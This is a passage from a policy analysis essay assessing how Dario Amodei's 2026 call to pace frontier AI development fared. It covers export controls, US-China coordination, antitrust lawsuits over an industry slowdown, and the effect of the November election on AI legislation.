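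By late November, Amodei's requests had fared very unevenly.

| Amodei's request | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in every frontier company | Anthropic and OpenAI have committed; the White House accord asks for outside auditors or evaluators but is voluntary |
| Limits on pace among companies in democracies | No agreed limit; signatories of the accord will meet to develop standards |
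| Coordination with China | An incident channel, a dialogue and an unwritten understanding on military decisions, with no limit on pace |
| No powerful chips for China | China may still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, but nothing more advanced |
| No remote access through other countries | New American rule on 16 November |

The administration acted most on controls that restrain China and on voluntary checks that companies had already accepted, but it did nothing to slow American development.

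### Lawsuits and elections

Amodei had warned that an agreement among companies might be illegal, and within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press covered the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Customers usually benefit when companies compete to improve their products, so a joint promise to improve them more slowly is an obvious target for antitrust law.

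Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust*, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The suit makes private coordination riskier, but a limit imposed by law would largely avoid the problem, since companies that slow down to comply with a statute have not conspired with each other. The suit therefore gives companies that want to slow down another reason to ask for legislation.

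On 12 November a second group of plaintiffs sued for the opposite reason. Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, they relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A victory would create a unilateral limit, because a Californian court can't stop AI development in China. The case could also make executives more cautious in public, which would leave campaigners with fewer warnings to quote.

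The Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. AI was a newly prominent issue, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

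Some Democrats want far more than pacing. Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote in late November that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this couldn't wait until 2027. She was responding to a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about losing control of superintelligence. Ansari already wanted a ban, and Wang's public warning gave her a new occasion to demand one, much as the 2023 letter did for Sanders.

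The election may, however, make a deal with China harder. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling they would push hard for strict chip export controls. An economist in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, thought Trump was now less able to deliver what he had promised Xi. A Congress that wants both domestic limits on AI and tighter chip controls would be following Amodei's plan fairly closely, and Beijing has already criticised that plan. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before the new Congress takes office.

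### Did the call make any difference?

The simplest explanation is that the diplomacy would have happened anyway. The September dialogue was scheduled before the essay appeared, and the channel closely resembles the protocol on cyberattacks and crisis communication that Lee described in May. Mythos and the summer's accidents gave both governments their own reasons to want the channel. Trump and Xi were also trying to preserve a trade truce, and an AI channel was an easy way to show progress.

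The call may still have helped. Amodei, Altman and others made AI risk front-page news just before the summit, and ABC News thought their remarks helped set the stage for it. Leaders who might have spent their time on tariffs had a reason to talk about AI, and officials who wanted a more ambitious channel could cite warnings from the heads of the companies. But neither government credited the essay, and specialists had already been discussing everything in the agreement.

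The case that the essay hurt the chances of an agreement rests on the public reactions. Guo called it fearmongering and Trump called slowing down a conspiracy, yet the talks went ahead and both governments agreed to more. If the essay did any harm, it was probably by making pacing harder to negotiate. An American official who raised the speed of development after mid-September would have been repeating an idea that the president had ridiculed and that Chinese state media had linked to containment. The Center for American Progress had hoped the dialogue would take up pacing, but none of the announced results mention it. That outcome was unlikely even before the essay, though, so its absence is weak evidence that the essay did harm.

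The call probably had little effect on whether the two countries talked, though it probably somewhat influenced what American companies promised at home. Its effect on the chance of a future limit is much harder to judge without the two governments' private records.

### Pacing or containment?

Even those records might not show how China would respond to a request only to slow down, because Amodei never made that request on its own. He asked for both pacing and containment in the same essay, and Chinese officials reacted to the whole essay.

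The November chip rule allows a partial comparison, because it sought to contain China without calling for a slowdown. China's commerce ministry still threatened countermeasures, which makes it more likely that chip controls were also what provoked Beijing in September. Trump rejected the slowdown and then tightened the chip controls. Beijing therefore seems to have objected mainly to the plan's chip controls, and Trump mainly to its slowdown.

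This reading could easily be wrong. Chinese officials may react differently to a company head who competes with Chinese developers than to the Commerce Department, and a threat over an actual rule doesn't show how much of the anger at an essay was about chips. They might also dislike pacing but attack containment because that wins them more sympathy abroad. To find out which they object to, we would need a prominent American call for a mutual slowdown that left out chip controls, preferably from someone with no commercial interest in AI. The July employees' letter came closer, but it asked only for preparation.

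In Amodei's plan, the two demands also depend on each other. Every measure that holds China back allows a longer American slowdown. Removing the chip controls to please Beijing would shorten the slowdown the United States could sustain alone and make any slowdown depend more on China's consent, but keeping the controls makes that consent less likely.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei applauded the new channel with China and outlined an American law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and repeated that the United States should pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".
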